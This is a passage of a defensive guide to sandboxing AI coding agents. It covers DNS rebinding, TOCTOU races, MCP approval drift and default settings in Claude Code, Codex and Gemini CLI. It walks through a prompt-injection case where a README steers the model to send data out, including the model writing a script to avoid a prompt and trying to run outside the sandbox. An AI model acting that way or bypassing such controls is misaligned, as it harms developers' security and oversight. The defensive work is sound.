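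Networks that carry IPv4 traffic over IPv6 use further formats, such as NAT64 and 6to4, which embed an IPv4 address for a gateway to extract. WICG's list doesn't include these formats, so a tool that copied the list would treat them as public. Python's standard address library flags both, according to Aizen's advisory, but misses fec0::/10. Refusing every NAT64 address would be too strict on an IPv6-only network, because programs there need NAT64 to reach IPv4 websites. Extracting and testing the embedded address works on IPv6-only networks as well as others.

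No general list can identify every internal service. Include Security notes that some companies give internal machines ordinary public addresses and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders out. WICG mentions a similar problem with company networks that use IPv6. An administrator has to add those address ranges to the list by hand.

### Four places to enforce the check

The algorithm can run inside the HTTP client. In 2016, Include Security released libraries that do this. They replace ordinary HTTP clients and, by default, block every request to an internal address. They are easy to add to an existing tool, but every developer on the project has to remember to use them. Include Security names five HTTP clients for Ruby alone, and a third-party package that makes its own requests won't use the safe library.

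Some clients instead let the developer supply a hook, a function that runs just before each connection. In Go, the client looks up the name, creates a socket and then passes the hook the exact address and port it will use. If the hook returns an error, Go abandons the connection. Earlier lookups don't affect this check, and redirects need no extra code because a new connection triggers the hook again. The client keeps the original hostname, so the Host header and certificate check work as usual. Ayer's example permits only ports 80 and 443 on public addresses, which would also keep a fetch tool away from services on other ports.

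A hook gives no protection if the client uses a proxy, because the hook receives the proxy's address instead of the website's. Ayer's example follows the proxy environment variables, so it would have this weakness on a machine where they are set. OpenClaw's second flaw also involved those variables.

Include Security also tried a broader hook that intercepted the lookup and connection functions throughout a process. It didn't cover Go programs, which can make system calls without those functions. The company abandoned the hook because one application may need to reach an internal service for some requests but not others, and the hook had no good way to tell those requests apart. Sandlock's supervisor also acts at connection time, but it intercepts the system call itself, so hostile code can't avoid it by using a different library.

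The third place is an egress proxy. The program sends the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks it up, checks the addresses and connects. Include Security prefers this option and recommends Smokescreen, Stripe's open-source proxy, which refuses internal addresses by default. One proxy can cover every program and log their requests. However, somebody has to maintain it, and it protects only if programs can't reach the network any other way.

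The last place to check the address is the firewall, which can block internal ranges regardless of which hostname resolved to them. It checks the packets themselves, so there is no gap between the check and the connection. If the traffic goes through a proxy, the rules also have to cover the proxy's outgoing connections, because the program's own packets are addressed to the proxy.

If one part of an application needs an internal service, a firewall rule that permits the connection usually permits it for the rest of the application too. Services on the machine's loopback address are also hard to protect with a firewall. Most firewall rules can't distinguish a fetch tool running under the developer's account from the developer's browser, so the tool needs its own account, container or network namespace.

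Include Security is wary of combining several of these methods, because each may need its own copy of the list of allowed domains. The objection is fair for domain lists, which change often. Internal address ranges rarely change, so blocking them in both the proxy and the firewall adds little upkeep.

Some DNS resolvers offer a partial alternative by removing internal addresses from answers about outside names. This protects every program that uses the resolver, but it doesn't stop a redirect to a numeric address. It can also break company services that have public names and internal addresses.

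### Why a headless browser is hard to pin

A harness can pin an ordinary HTTP client because it controls the function that opens the connection. But it gives a headless browser only a URL, and the browser itself looks up the hostnames of the page and any images, scripts and data the page requests. Chromium has a launch option that fixes the address of chosen hostnames, but the harness can't know in advance which hostnames a page will use.

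Tools such as Playwright let the harness inspect each request before the browser sends it. But the harness has only the hostname at that point, and the browser looks up the address after the harness approves the request. The harness can read the server's address after the reply arrives, but by then any internal service at that address has already received the request.

The limits therefore have to be enforced outside the browser. The harness can run the browser in a network namespace or container whose only exit is an egress proxy, which resolves hostnames and checks the addresses. A firewall should also block internal ranges. By default, Chromium bypasses its configured proxy for URLs that contain a loopback or link-local address, so a proxy setting alone would miss a redirect to 127.0.0.1. In a separate namespace, that redirect reaches only that namespace's loopback interface.

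### Pinning at the start or for each request

Sandlock pins each permitted hostname for the life of the sandbox, so later changes to the DNS record don't affect the command. Wang and Zheng exclude wildcards such as `*.example.com` because the supervisor needs a definite address for every name, and a wildcard covers names that Sandlock couldn't look up in advance.

The other drawback of pinning is that large websites move traffic between servers, so a pinned address may stop working while the site is still available. Sandlock refuses the new address, and the command fails. This should be rare for the short commands that Wang and Zheng have in mind, because each command gets a new sandbox and new lookups. It is more likely to affect a development server that runs for hours.

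An old address may also pass to a different customer of the same cloud provider. A command that uses HTTPS will detect the change, because the new server can't present the right certificate.

Pinning an address doesn't restrict a command to one website because, as Wang and Zheng point out, an attacker's site may share an address with a permitted service. To distinguish the two, Sandlock has to decrypt HTTPS traffic and check the requests.

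Pinning for each request, as in the pseudocode, means looking up and testing the address again for every connection. This handles changing addresses and works with wildcards or the whole public web. But the domain's owner can choose a new address each time, so the protection depends on recognising every internal address. Each lookup can also carry data out in the hostname.

For a command that needs two package hosts, pinning the addresses at the start is stricter and probably convenient enough. A tool for reading documentation on any website has to pin the address for each request, because nobody can list the hosts beforehand. A sandbox that pins at the start should still check the addresses, since a permitted name might already point to an internal service.

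### What certificate checks stop

Even in a tool without pinning, certificate checks stop most rebinding over HTTPS before the client sends its web request.

Certificates don't apply to plain HTTP, and an HTTPS page can redirect to an HTTP address. A tool could refuse HTTP entirely, including after redirects, but then it couldn't read sites that still don't offer HTTPS. Certificates also don't help if the URL contains the real name of an internal server, which may have a valid certificate for that name. The certificate shows that the server is entitled to use the name, but it doesn't show whether the server is on the public internet.

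By the time the certificate check fails, the client has already connected and sent its first TLS message. The resulting error or delay may reveal whether a service is listening at that address. Checking the address before connecting prevents this.

### Protecting services on the developer's machine

A hostile page in the developer's own browser can also try to reach a local service. Changes to the fetch tool don't prevent this, so the service needs its own protection.

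A service used only by the developer's machine should listen on a loopback address. Other devices then can't connect to it, although the browser and the fetch tool on the same machine still can. NemoClaw lost this protection when it made Ollama listen on every network interface.

The service should accept a request only if its Host header is on a short fixed list, such as `localhost:8080` and `127.0.0.1:8080`. This stops requests that arrive through rebinding.

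An Origin check covers a different case, where a page on another site sends a request straight to `localhost`. The Host header is then correct, but the Origin header contains the other site's origin. The service should accept only origins on a fixed list, without Ollama's exception, which also accepts any Origin that matches the Host header.

An Origin check can't replace the Host check. Browsers normally omit the Origin header when a page sends a GET request to its own origin, and after rebinding, the local service appears to be that origin. A service that accepts requests without the header would accept the rebound page's GET requests. Browsers usually omit the header when requesting images from other sites too, so a GET request should never change anything on the service.

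A program other than a browser can put any value in these headers, so neither check stops it. The service can require a password or a random token that it creates at start-up. A hostile page doesn't have the token, and the browser won't send a cookie it saved for `localhost` to `docs.example`. Include Security recommends authentication for all internal services, partly because a firewall can't always block access to them. The token has to be stored where sandboxed commands can't read it, or a hostile install script could use it.

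### The browser's local network prompt

Chrome and Firefox now require a public website to get the user's permission before it connects to the local network or the user's own machine. WICG's draft specification applies this rule to the address the browser connects to, and requires a check for every new connection because of DNS rebinding. In the draft, the check comes after the connection opens but before the browser sends the request, though WICG plans to move it earlier.

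Only a page in a secure context, which usually means one loaded over HTTPS, can obtain the permission. According to MDN's *Local network access*, requests from other pages to local addresses fail. This should stop the usual rebinding attack without prompting the user, because the hostile page has to use plain HTTP.

An HTTPS page can still request permission to contact `localhost` directly. A developer who grants it may expose more than one service, because the draft lets browsers use one permission for the whole local network. The permission may also remain valid after the developer moves to another network.

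The rule has spread in stages:

- Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142. According to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*, version 145 split it into separate permissions for the local network and for loopback addresses.
- WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions, were outside Chrome's original rule. In March 2026, Chrome's developers approved a plan to include them from version 147, as Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) records.
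- Firefox began a gradual desktop rollout with version 151, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). The news site CyberInsider reports that the prompt became the default for desktop users in version 153, and that version 154 added WebSockets.
- WebKit, the engine behind Safari, had not taken a public position when Chromium asked for one. Android's WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, grants the permission automatically.

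These prompts may be rare enough that people will read them. In February 2026, Chrome's usage counter for WebSocket connections to local addresses was at roughly 0.1%, and a Chrome developer thought websites checking for fraud probably inflated that figure.

The permission gives little protection to a browser behind a local proxy. Chromium treats a page that came through a proxy as if it came from the proxy's address. If that address is internal, the page can contact other addresses in the same category without a prompt. This affects a headless browser whose egress proxy is on a loopback address. The permission also doesn't cover a fetch tool that makes requests without a browser. WICG warns makers of local services not to rely on the permission.

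### Defences against each error

The middle columns separate what a developer can fix in the tool or service from the limits that still apply if that fix fails.

| Error | Fix in the tool or service | Limit outside it | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check never looks up the name | Look it up and test every address | Egress proxy or firewall that blocks internal ranges | A longer list of forbidden names |
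| Another component looks up the name again | Connect to the tested address | Egress proxy that does the lookup itself; firewall | A faster or repeated check |
| A failed lookup counts as safe | Refuse the request | Egress proxy or firewall | Pinning only after successful lookups |
| The check ignores redirects | Run the whole function for each redirect | Egress proxy or firewall | Pinning only the first address |
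| The check ignores what a page loads | No reliable fix in a headless browser | Separate network with an egress proxy and a firewall | Checking only the page's own URL |
| An internal address has an unusual form | Test the binary address, including any IPv4 address inside IPv6 | Firewall rules for both IPv4 and IPv6 | Comparing text |
| A proxy receives the request | Disable the proxy for this tool, unless it is the egress filter | Address check in the proxy | A hook in the client |
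| A web page reaches a local service | Fixed Host and Origin lists, and a token | The browser's local network permission | Listening only on loopback |

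## Checks that go stale in files, system calls and approvals

A file path, like a domain name, can point to one place when a program checks it and to another when the program uses it. Similar gaps occur when a supervisor inspects a system call before it runs, when a developer approves a tool that later changes, and when an agent acts on a file it read several minutes ago.

### A path that changes after the check

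A symbolic link is a folder entry that redirects any program opening it to another path. Suppose the harness has a file-writing tool that runs outside the command sandbox and may write only in the project folder. The agent calls this tool to write `docs/notes.txt`.

1. The tool works out where the path leads, finds that it is inside the project and approves it.
2. A test process still running in the background replaces the `docs` folder with a link to a folder elsewhere on the machine.
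3. The tool opens `docs/notes.txt`, follows the link and writes outside the project.

The sandbox prevents the test process from writing to that other folder directly, but it doesn't normally prevent the process from creating the link, because the link is in the project folder and contains only a path. The harness then follows the link with the developer's full rights.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) is the classic account of such races in sandboxes. It draws on work on Janus, an early sandbox that paused a program's system calls while a separate process decided whether to allow them. Several obvious fixes failed. Resolving every link and then checking the resulting path doesn't help, because another process can still replace any folder on that path. Forbidding the program to create links to protected files doesn't cover links that already exist or that other programs create. If the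 program is forbidden to create or rename any link, it can still rename a folder that contains one, which can change where the link leads.

Linux also has a flag, `O_NOFOLLOW`, that makes opening a file fail if the file is a link. It applies only to the last part of the path, so in the example it would cover `notes.txt` but not `docs`.

The race can also happen without a link, because `..` in a path means the parent folder, which changes if another process moves the current folder. Garfinkel noted that researchers had paid little attention to this version, although it doesn't seem to be unique to sandboxes.

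### Opening the file before checking it

When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. The descriptor stays attached to that file even if another process renames it or puts something else at its path. The tool can therefore pin a file much as it would pin an address. It opens the file first, uses the descriptor to get the file's details from the kernel, checks them, and then reads or writes through the same descriptor.

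Opening the file must be harmless. If the tool opens it in a mode that empties it, its contents are lost before the check. If the file doesn't exist yet, the tool should instead open and check the parent folder, then create the file relative to that folder's descriptor.

Since version 5.6, Linux has offered a system call, `openat2`, that checks a path while looking it up. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes its options for programs that handle untrusted paths. The tool opens the project folder once and passes the folder's descriptor with each path. With the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses the request if any step of the lookup leads outside the folder. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` instead treats the folder as the top of the file tree, so a link to `/etc/hosts` leads to `etc/hosts` inside the project.

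If another process moves a folder during the lookup, the kernel sometimes can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the allowed folder. It then returns an error, and the tool can safely try again because each attempt repeats the check.

A stricter option, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, refuses links in every part of the path. The Linux man-pages warn against using it indiscriminately, because links are common and refusing them may break working programs. JavaScript projects, for example, often contain links to the command-line tools they install. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` usually suits a coding agent better because it still allows relative links that stay inside the project.

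`openat2` doesn't catch hard links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and involves no redirection. The sandbox has to stop commands from creating a hard link in the project to a protected file, as Landlock does. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for `openat2`, so the tool's developer has to make the system call directly or find a library that does. That is still safer than writing the lookup by hand. FreeBSD's first version of a similar feature had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it.

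Stale checks are less of a problem for commands inside the sandbox, because Landlock applies its file rules in the kernel at the moment of access. Wang and Zheng leave all of Sandlock's path rules to Landlock for this reason. The harness's own file tools need the most care, since they have more rights than the commands whose files they open.

### When the kernel reads an argument again

A supervisor that inspects system calls has the same problem one level down. Unlike a seccomp filter, a supervisor can follow a pointer into the program's memory and read the address of a requested connection, but that address can then change:

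1. One thread of the program asks to connect, and the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and finds it on the allowlist.
3. A second thread, which is still running, writes a different address to the same place in memory.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel reads the address from memory and connects to the second one.

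This follows the same sequence as DNS rebinding, with shared memory in place of the attacker's name server. Garfinkel calls it an argument race. It affects file names and network addresses but not plain numbers, which the kernel copies as soon as the call begins.

Janus avoided argument races by copying the arguments into kernel memory before the check. Both the supervisor and the system call then used that copy. The copying code took up about a quarter of Janus's kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

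Copying wasn't enough for programs with several threads, because threads share more than memory, including the current folder. If one thread asks to open `shadow` while the current folder is `/tmp`, and another changes the folder to `/etc` after the check, the name now refers to the system's password file. Janus didn't support such programs. A coding agent's sandbox has to support them, since Node.js and many other development tools use threads.

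The notification feature that Linux now offers supervisors doesn't copy a system call's arguments into the kernel before the check. *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that if the supervisor replies "continue", an attacker may rewrite the arguments first, so the feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block it if the arguments were changed to something dangerous.

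Sandlock does use the feature to enforce a policy. Whether that is safe depends on how Sandlock handles the kernel's second read. It uses one method for connections and another for starting programs.

### Connecting from the supervisor's own copy

When a connection needs a host check, Sandlock never lets the original system call continue. Wang and Zheng describe a supervisor that makes the connection on the program's behalf. The supervisor first gets a duplicate of the program's socket, the object through which the program sends and receives network data. It then reads the destination address once into its own memory, checks that copy and uses it to connect. Both sockets refer to the same connection, so the program can carry on as if it had connected by itself. The kernel never reads the address in the program's memory, so changing it after the supervisor has read it has no effect.

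The supervisor must also make sure it read the right memory. The program may exit while the supervisor is working, and Linux may give its process ID to an unrelated program. A signal can also interrupt the call, and the program may then reuse that memory for something else. The Linux man-pages require the supervisor to check that the call is still waiting, after reading the memory and before using what it read. Sandlock makes this check around each read.

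Under these rules, the supervisor handles the initial connection and each message the program sends, so the delay recurs. For a short exchange, Wang and Zheng measured a rise of 35 microseconds in the median round trip, from 20 without a sandbox to 55 with one. The 99th percentile rose from 33 to 114 microseconds. Docker's median was 19 microseconds, because its established connections stay in the kernel.

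The delay might be noticeable in a test suite that makes many tiny requests to a local service. TCP rules that restrict only the port avoid it, because Landlock can enforce them without the supervisor.

### Freezing the arguments of a new program

The supervisor can't call `execve` for another process in the same way, because `execve` replaces the program inside the process that calls it. So the original call has to continue, and the kernel reads its arguments from memory that other threads can change.

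Sandlock instead uses ptrace, Linux's debugging interface, to pause every other thread in the process and every other process that could change the same memory. It then reads the argument array, applies the developer's policy and lets the call continue while the others remain paused.

A hostile program might try to get around this by creating a thread that the supervisor isn't tracking. Sandlock therefore registers each new thread or process before it can run the program's code. If Sandlock can't register or freeze them all, for example because the machine's security settings block ptrace, it doesn't start the program.

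Wang and Zheng don't report how long a freeze takes, but they report that Sandlock made about 1,900 copies of a prepared process per second with this kind of policy on, and about 30% more with it off. The difference is roughly 120 microseconds per process, which matters little to an agent that starts a few dozen commands a minute but could slow a large build somewhat.

Wang and Zheng treat even frozen arguments as a signal rather than a boundary, because a program's name doesn't show what it does. When a command mentions `curl`, their sample policy only adds a flag to the record. For protection, it relies on removing network access and blocking a sensitive file.

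If a policy tightens the limits only when it detects that the tests have started, hostile code could delay the change by starting the tests in a way the policy doesn't detect. A harness that starts the tests itself, as a separate command, can apply the stricter limits from the beginning.

### Acting before the developer has answered

An approval can also fail because the program acts before the user gives it, as in the two Claude Code trust flaws described at the start. The first flaw required only that the developer start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025).

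An attacker could exploit the second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, without running any project code. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* explains that a repository could include a settings file that changed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address for model requests. Claude Code read the file and sent requests to that address before it displayed the prompt, possibly exposing the developer's API key.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported both flaws for the security company Check Point in *Caught in the Hook*. They name hooks, MCP servers and environment variables as ways for a project's configuration to run commands or steal keys. Teams use all three to share a working set-up, so removing them would be a poor fix.

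Developers with automatic updates received Anthropic's fixes for both flaws. A third flaw of the same kind, fixed earlier in version 1.0.39, involved Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how, on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, a project's Yarn plugins could run before the developer accepted the prompt.

The Yarn case is easy to overlook because the project's code can run without the harness loading it directly. If the harness starts a helper program in the folder, the helper may read the project's configuration and run whatever it finds there. Until the developer answers, the harness should only display the folder's contents. It shouldn't apply the project's settings, start its tool servers or run any helper that does either.

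### Tying an approval to its contents

A developer may also carefully review and approve a configuration, then receive a different one with the next update. If the harness records only the name of the folder or tool, the old approval applies to the new contents. Likewise, in the Docker Sandboxes flaw, an approval for a service remained valid after the destination for its key changed.

Approval of an MCP server can also go stale. The server sends the harness a list of tools, with a description of each for the model to read. After a developer approves a server that offers a harmless search tool, the server can change what the tool does or add instructions for the model to its description. Rashidi found that researchers study MCP threats and TOCTOU faults in separate literatures, although both concern programs that don't recheck something after it changes.

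The harness can prevent much of this by recording a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same one is not practical. Package managers use hashes in lock files to detect altered downloads. The following pseudocode does the same for approvals:

```
approve(item):
    contents = read(item)
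    show contents to the developer
    if the developer agrees:
        save hash(contents) outside the sandbox

use(item):
    contents = read(item)
    if hash(contents) differs from the saved hash:
        show the changes and ask again
        refuse unless the developer agrees
        save the new hash
    act on contents
```

The last line acts on the same contents that the function hashed. If it opened the file again, another process could replace the file between the comparison and the second open. The harness also has to keep the saved hashes where no sandboxed command can write, or hostile code could approve its own changes.

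A hash protects only what the harness includes in the calculation:

| Approval | What to hash | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings and hooks | The settings file and each script it names | Other programs that the scripts start |
| `npm test` | The test script in `package.json` | The test files and installed packages |
| A local MCP server | Its program files and tool descriptions | Anything it downloads while running |
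| A remote MCP server | Its tool descriptions and argument types | The code on the server |

Extending the hash to every test file would close the gap for `npm test` but cause a prompt each time the agent edited a test, which it often has to do. Developers would soon approve those prompts without reading them. When a command depends on files that change often, it makes more sense to run it without a prompt in a sandbox that limits what it can do. Hashes suit hooks, settings and tool descriptions, which rarely change and often take effect outside the sandbox.

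The harness can't inspect a remote server's code. It can detect a changed description, but the server's operator can change its behaviour without changing the description. The developer has to trust the operator and limit what the agent sends to the server.

An approval can outlast its purpose even if nothing in the approved file changes. For example, a developer may let the agent contact a staging server to investigate one bug, and the permission may still be in effect a week later. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that gives an agent time-limited permissions and withdraws each one when the subtask that needed it ends. A harness without such a system can at least make "for this command" or "for this session" the default answer in its approval prompts.

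### When the agent's own information is out of date

An agent works from whatever it last read. Suppose it reads a configuration file, and while it spends a minute planning a change, the developer corrects a setting in the same file. If the agent then overwrites the whole file with a version based on what it read, the correction is lost. This can happen by accident, but an attacker who can change the file at the right moment could also exploit the gap.

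Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of TOCTOU faults in agents of this kind. They started with AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks that involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, and removed the prompt injection tasks and those that needed fewer than two tool calls. They then examined the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks, which form TOCTOU-Bench, and judged that 56 contained a possible fault, in which a later call relied on something that might have changed since an earlier call read it.

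They tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model that is now several generations old:

- **Prompt rewriting** rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring** uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o compiled from the tools' descriptions. The monitor stops the agent before it completes such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned itself.
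- **Tool fusing** combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model doesn't have to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences together, the share of executed sequences that contained a fault fell from 12% to 8%. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the drop is from about eight tasks to about five. A difference of three tasks with one model could easily be chance, and *Mind the Gap* reports no margin of error. It also doesn't explain how the 12% fits with the 55 vulnerable plans, which would be 83% of the tasks. The figures count sequences that someone might exploit, not successful attacks, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

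The combined defences shorten the gap by 95%, but still leave 0.08 seconds between the two calls. A gap that short would prevent most accidental conflicts, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who can watch for the first call and respond automatically. A fused tool closes the gap only if the service it contacts can check and act in one operation.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies an even smaller interval in agents that control a web browser. The page can change after the agent has chosen what to click but before the click arrives, so the same click may do something different. Fusing two tool calls wouldn't help, because the change happens within a single step.

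A more dependable remedy for coding agents is to make each action conditional on the state the agent last read. An editing tool can require the exact old text along with the new text, and fail if the old text is no longer in the file. In the configuration example, the agent would then change only the lines it intended to. If the developer had already edited those lines, the tool would return an error and the agent would have to read the file again.

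Git has a similar safeguard for a forced push, which overwrites a branch on a server. The `--force-with-lease` option lets the agent name the commit it expects to find there, and Git refuses the push if someone has since added another. Many web services also let a program send a version number with an update and reject the update if that version is out of date.

A local editing tool may still have a brief gap between comparing the old text and saving the new file. The comparison will catch an edit a developer made a minute ago, but a hostile process writing to the same folder could change the file during the gap. Stopping the agent's background processes before an important edit, or giving each agent a separate copy of the project, removes most of the programs that could interfere.

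## How current agents combine the restrictions, and how to test them

Agents differ in which of these restrictions they turn on by default. The table compares three agents that run on the developer's own machine. Defaults change often, so each heading gives the date of the documentation. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*, and the Gemini CLI entries come from Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

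| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (May and June 2026) | Gemini CLI (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No, for the sandbox around the whole agent |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder, in the default macOS profile |
| Default network access in the sandbox | None until someone approves a host | None | Unrestricted, in the default macOS profile |
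| What runs outside the sandbox | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | Web search, and commands that a rule or an approval releases | Little, because the sandbox covers the whole agent |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | Warns at start-up; uses a bundled helper if bubblewrap is missing | Google's guide doesn't specify |

Gemini CLI also has a narrower sandbox for individual tools, such as the shell. Google doesn't list its default limits and explains only how to turn it off, which suggests that it is on by default. When a command needs more access, Gemini CLI can ask the developer to extend its permissions for that run only.

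Codex has the strictest defaults of the three, but a developer can easily weaken them by accident. Its network setting and domain filter are separate. Turning on network access without the filter gives commands unrestricted internet access, and turning on the filter alone does nothing.

Codex and Claude Code also differ in how they handle DNS rebinding. Codex's filter looks up each hostname and refuses it if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because Codex doesn't pin the address it checked, and recommends another control at a lower layer if hostile DNS is a concern.

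Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused to connect to an allowed hostname that resolves only to local addresses, such as loopback or the cloud metadata address. It still accepts one that resolves to a private address such as 10.0.0.5, so that developers can reach company servers. It also accepts a hostname with both a public and a local address, so the protection in that case depends on which address the proxy uses.

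Codex's cloud service runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages, away from the developer's files. Secrets that the developer configures are available during set-up, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. A hijacked agent therefore cannot read them, though a hostile install script that runs during set-up can.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Even with its sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed if bubblewrap is missing or the machine runs native Windows. In June 2026, Anthropic documented a warning for this case, but the October documentation doesn't mention one. A developer who moves to a new laptop could therefore lose the sandbox without noticing.

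Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at start-up if the sandbox is unavailable. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting covers commands that fail inside a running sandbox. A developer who wants the sandbox to fail closed needs to configure both.

Where these settings are stored also matters, because an unfamiliar repository can include its own Claude Code settings. If the developer turns off unsandboxed retries in a personal settings file, the repository can't turn them back on, but its other sandbox settings still apply, including any list of commands to run outside the sandbox. If the developer instead passes the setting at launch with `--settings`, Claude Code 2.1.285 or later ignores everything in the repository's files that loosens the sandbox. An administrator can get the same result with centrally managed settings.

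Codex warns the developer if its bundled helper can't create the namespace it needs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* doesn't specify whether commands then run without protection, so this is worth testing before relying on Codex's sandbox.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network access except to known destinations. Otherwise an attacker can send data out or open a remote shell, a connection for typing commands on the developer's machine.
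- Block writes outside the project folder. Hostile code could otherwise change a shell start-up file, or put a fake `python` or `node` where the developer's terminal will find it. Either would later run outside the sandbox.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and a hostile hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

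The team says these controls stop the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible. It bases this on its own experience and gives no figures.

NVIDIA's further recommendations are meant to make the machine harder to explore and to limit damage from hooks and kernel bugs. They include blocking reads outside the project, sandboxing the whole editor under a separate user account, using a separate kernel, and keeping secrets out of the agent's environment. It also recommends clearing sandboxes regularly, since an old one may still hold source code and credentials from earlier tasks.

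NVIDIA's remaining recommendation is that the developer approve every action that would break the sandbox's limits, each time it happens. Claude Code's ordinary network prompt does not meet this standard, because choosing "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session. But more frequent prompts would cause more approval fatigue, so the recommendation works only if the policy already permits everything the agent routinely needs.

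NVIDIA suggests arranging the rules in tiers. A company denylist protects critical files even if a developer approves access to them. The agent can work freely in the project folder, except on its configuration files, and specific rules allow access to the few outside resources it needs. Everything else requires approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar network policy for the company's own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

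Gemini CLI's default macOS profile doesn't meet NVIDIA's network requirement. Claude Code comes closer when its sandbox is on. Sandboxed commands can't write to its settings, hooks or MCP configuration, or to the project's editor settings and Git hooks, and developers can't exempt any of these paths. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads in each project. NVIDIA warns that such files give an attacker a lasting way to influence the agent, so developers should make `CLAUDE.md` read-only too.

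### A complete policy for the unfamiliar library

This policy is for a developer who uses Claude Code on Linux to fix the failing test. It assumes that all the library's dependencies come from the public npm registry.

| Part | Policy |
|---|---|
| Start-up | Turn on the sandbox, exit if it can't start and allow no retries outside it. Pass these settings at launch. |
| Files | Work in a fresh clone. Let commands write only there and in a temporary folder. Hide the rest of the home folder. Make configuration files and `CLAUDE.md` read-only. |
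| Environment | Pass only the variables that the build needs. Leave out the cloud credential and the SSH agent, and keep the model key from child processes. |
| Commands | Run sandboxed commands without prompts, but ask before `git push` or `curl`. |
| The harness's own tools | Give the file tools the same read limits as commands. Turn off the fetch tool, and don't load the repository's hooks or MCP servers. |
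| Network | Allow `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443 during installation and nothing during the tests. Refuse other hosts without a prompt. |
| Afterwards | Read the changes before running any of them outside the sandbox, then delete the clone. |

The easiest way to cut off the registry before the tests run is to use two sessions, one with the registry on the allowlist and one with an empty allowlist. Claude Code's auto mode can instead allow access to a host for a single command, but not while `strictAllowlist` is on.

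Permission rules can also change what the sandbox allows. When the sandbox's file limits are on, a rule that stops the file-reading tool from opening a secret file also stops sandboxed commands from opening it. But a rule that lets the fetch tool open a documentation site also adds that site to the sandbox's allowlist, so an install script can reach it too. Approving a single request to read a web page is safer than saving an allow rule.

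Some of this will need adjusting. npm normally keeps its cache in the home folder, so the developer has to move it to the temporary folder. If Node.js is installed in the home folder, commands need permission to read that folder.

Codex can express much of the same policy through its permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026. The example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable, blocks access to `.env` files inside it and allows only listed domains. But if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses its older sandbox settings and ignores the profile.

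### Following the README's request

Suppose the model treats the README's request to send settings to an outside server as an ordinary set-up step.

If the model proposes a `curl` command, the developer sees a prompt and may refuse. If the model writes a short Node.js script to do the same job, no rule matches and the script runs without a prompt. The developer may also approve the `curl` command without reading it. In both cases, the other limits have to contain what runs.

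The command first collects its environment variables. It finds the program search path and some build settings, but not the cloud credential. If the developer had forgotten to remove that credential, only the network limits would stop the command from sending it off the machine.

Next the command looks for keys in the home folder, and the sandbox blocks the read. The command can read the clone, but a fresh clone contains only the library's published files, not the developer's `.env` file. If the read limits failed, the network limits would have to protect the login key too. It could be worse if the write limits failed, because code added to a shell start-up file would later run with no network filter.

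Finally the command tries to contact the server. The proxy blocks the connection because the server isn't on the allowlist, and Claude Code names the blocked host in the command's result. The model may then try to run the command outside the sandbox, but the start-up settings prevent that. It also can't put the data in a web address and open it with the fetch tool, because that tool is off.

During installation, a hostile script could still leak whatever it had collected by publishing it to npm from the attacker's account. This policy's file and environment limits leave the script little worth publishing, so they still matter when the allowlist has only one entry. DNS rebinding is unlikely here because an attacker would need control over the registry's DNS records.

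If the proxy's filter failed completely, the attacker would receive some harmless settings and the library's published code. But the proxy runs on the developer's machine, so a flaw in it might also let a command reach the local database.

The file limits and the network limits both depend on bubblewrap, so both fail if the sandbox doesn't start. The clean environment would still protect the cloud credential, but a script could read the login key and send it anywhere. The start-up setting is therefore one of the most important parts of the policy. Running Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine adds another boundary and also covers what the built-in sandbox leaves out.

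### Testing the policy

A developer can check most of this in a few minutes with dummy data. They put one made-up secret in a file in the home folder and another in an environment variable, then run a small web server on 127.0.0.1 that logs every request. They also set up an outside test host that they control and that isn't on the allowlist.

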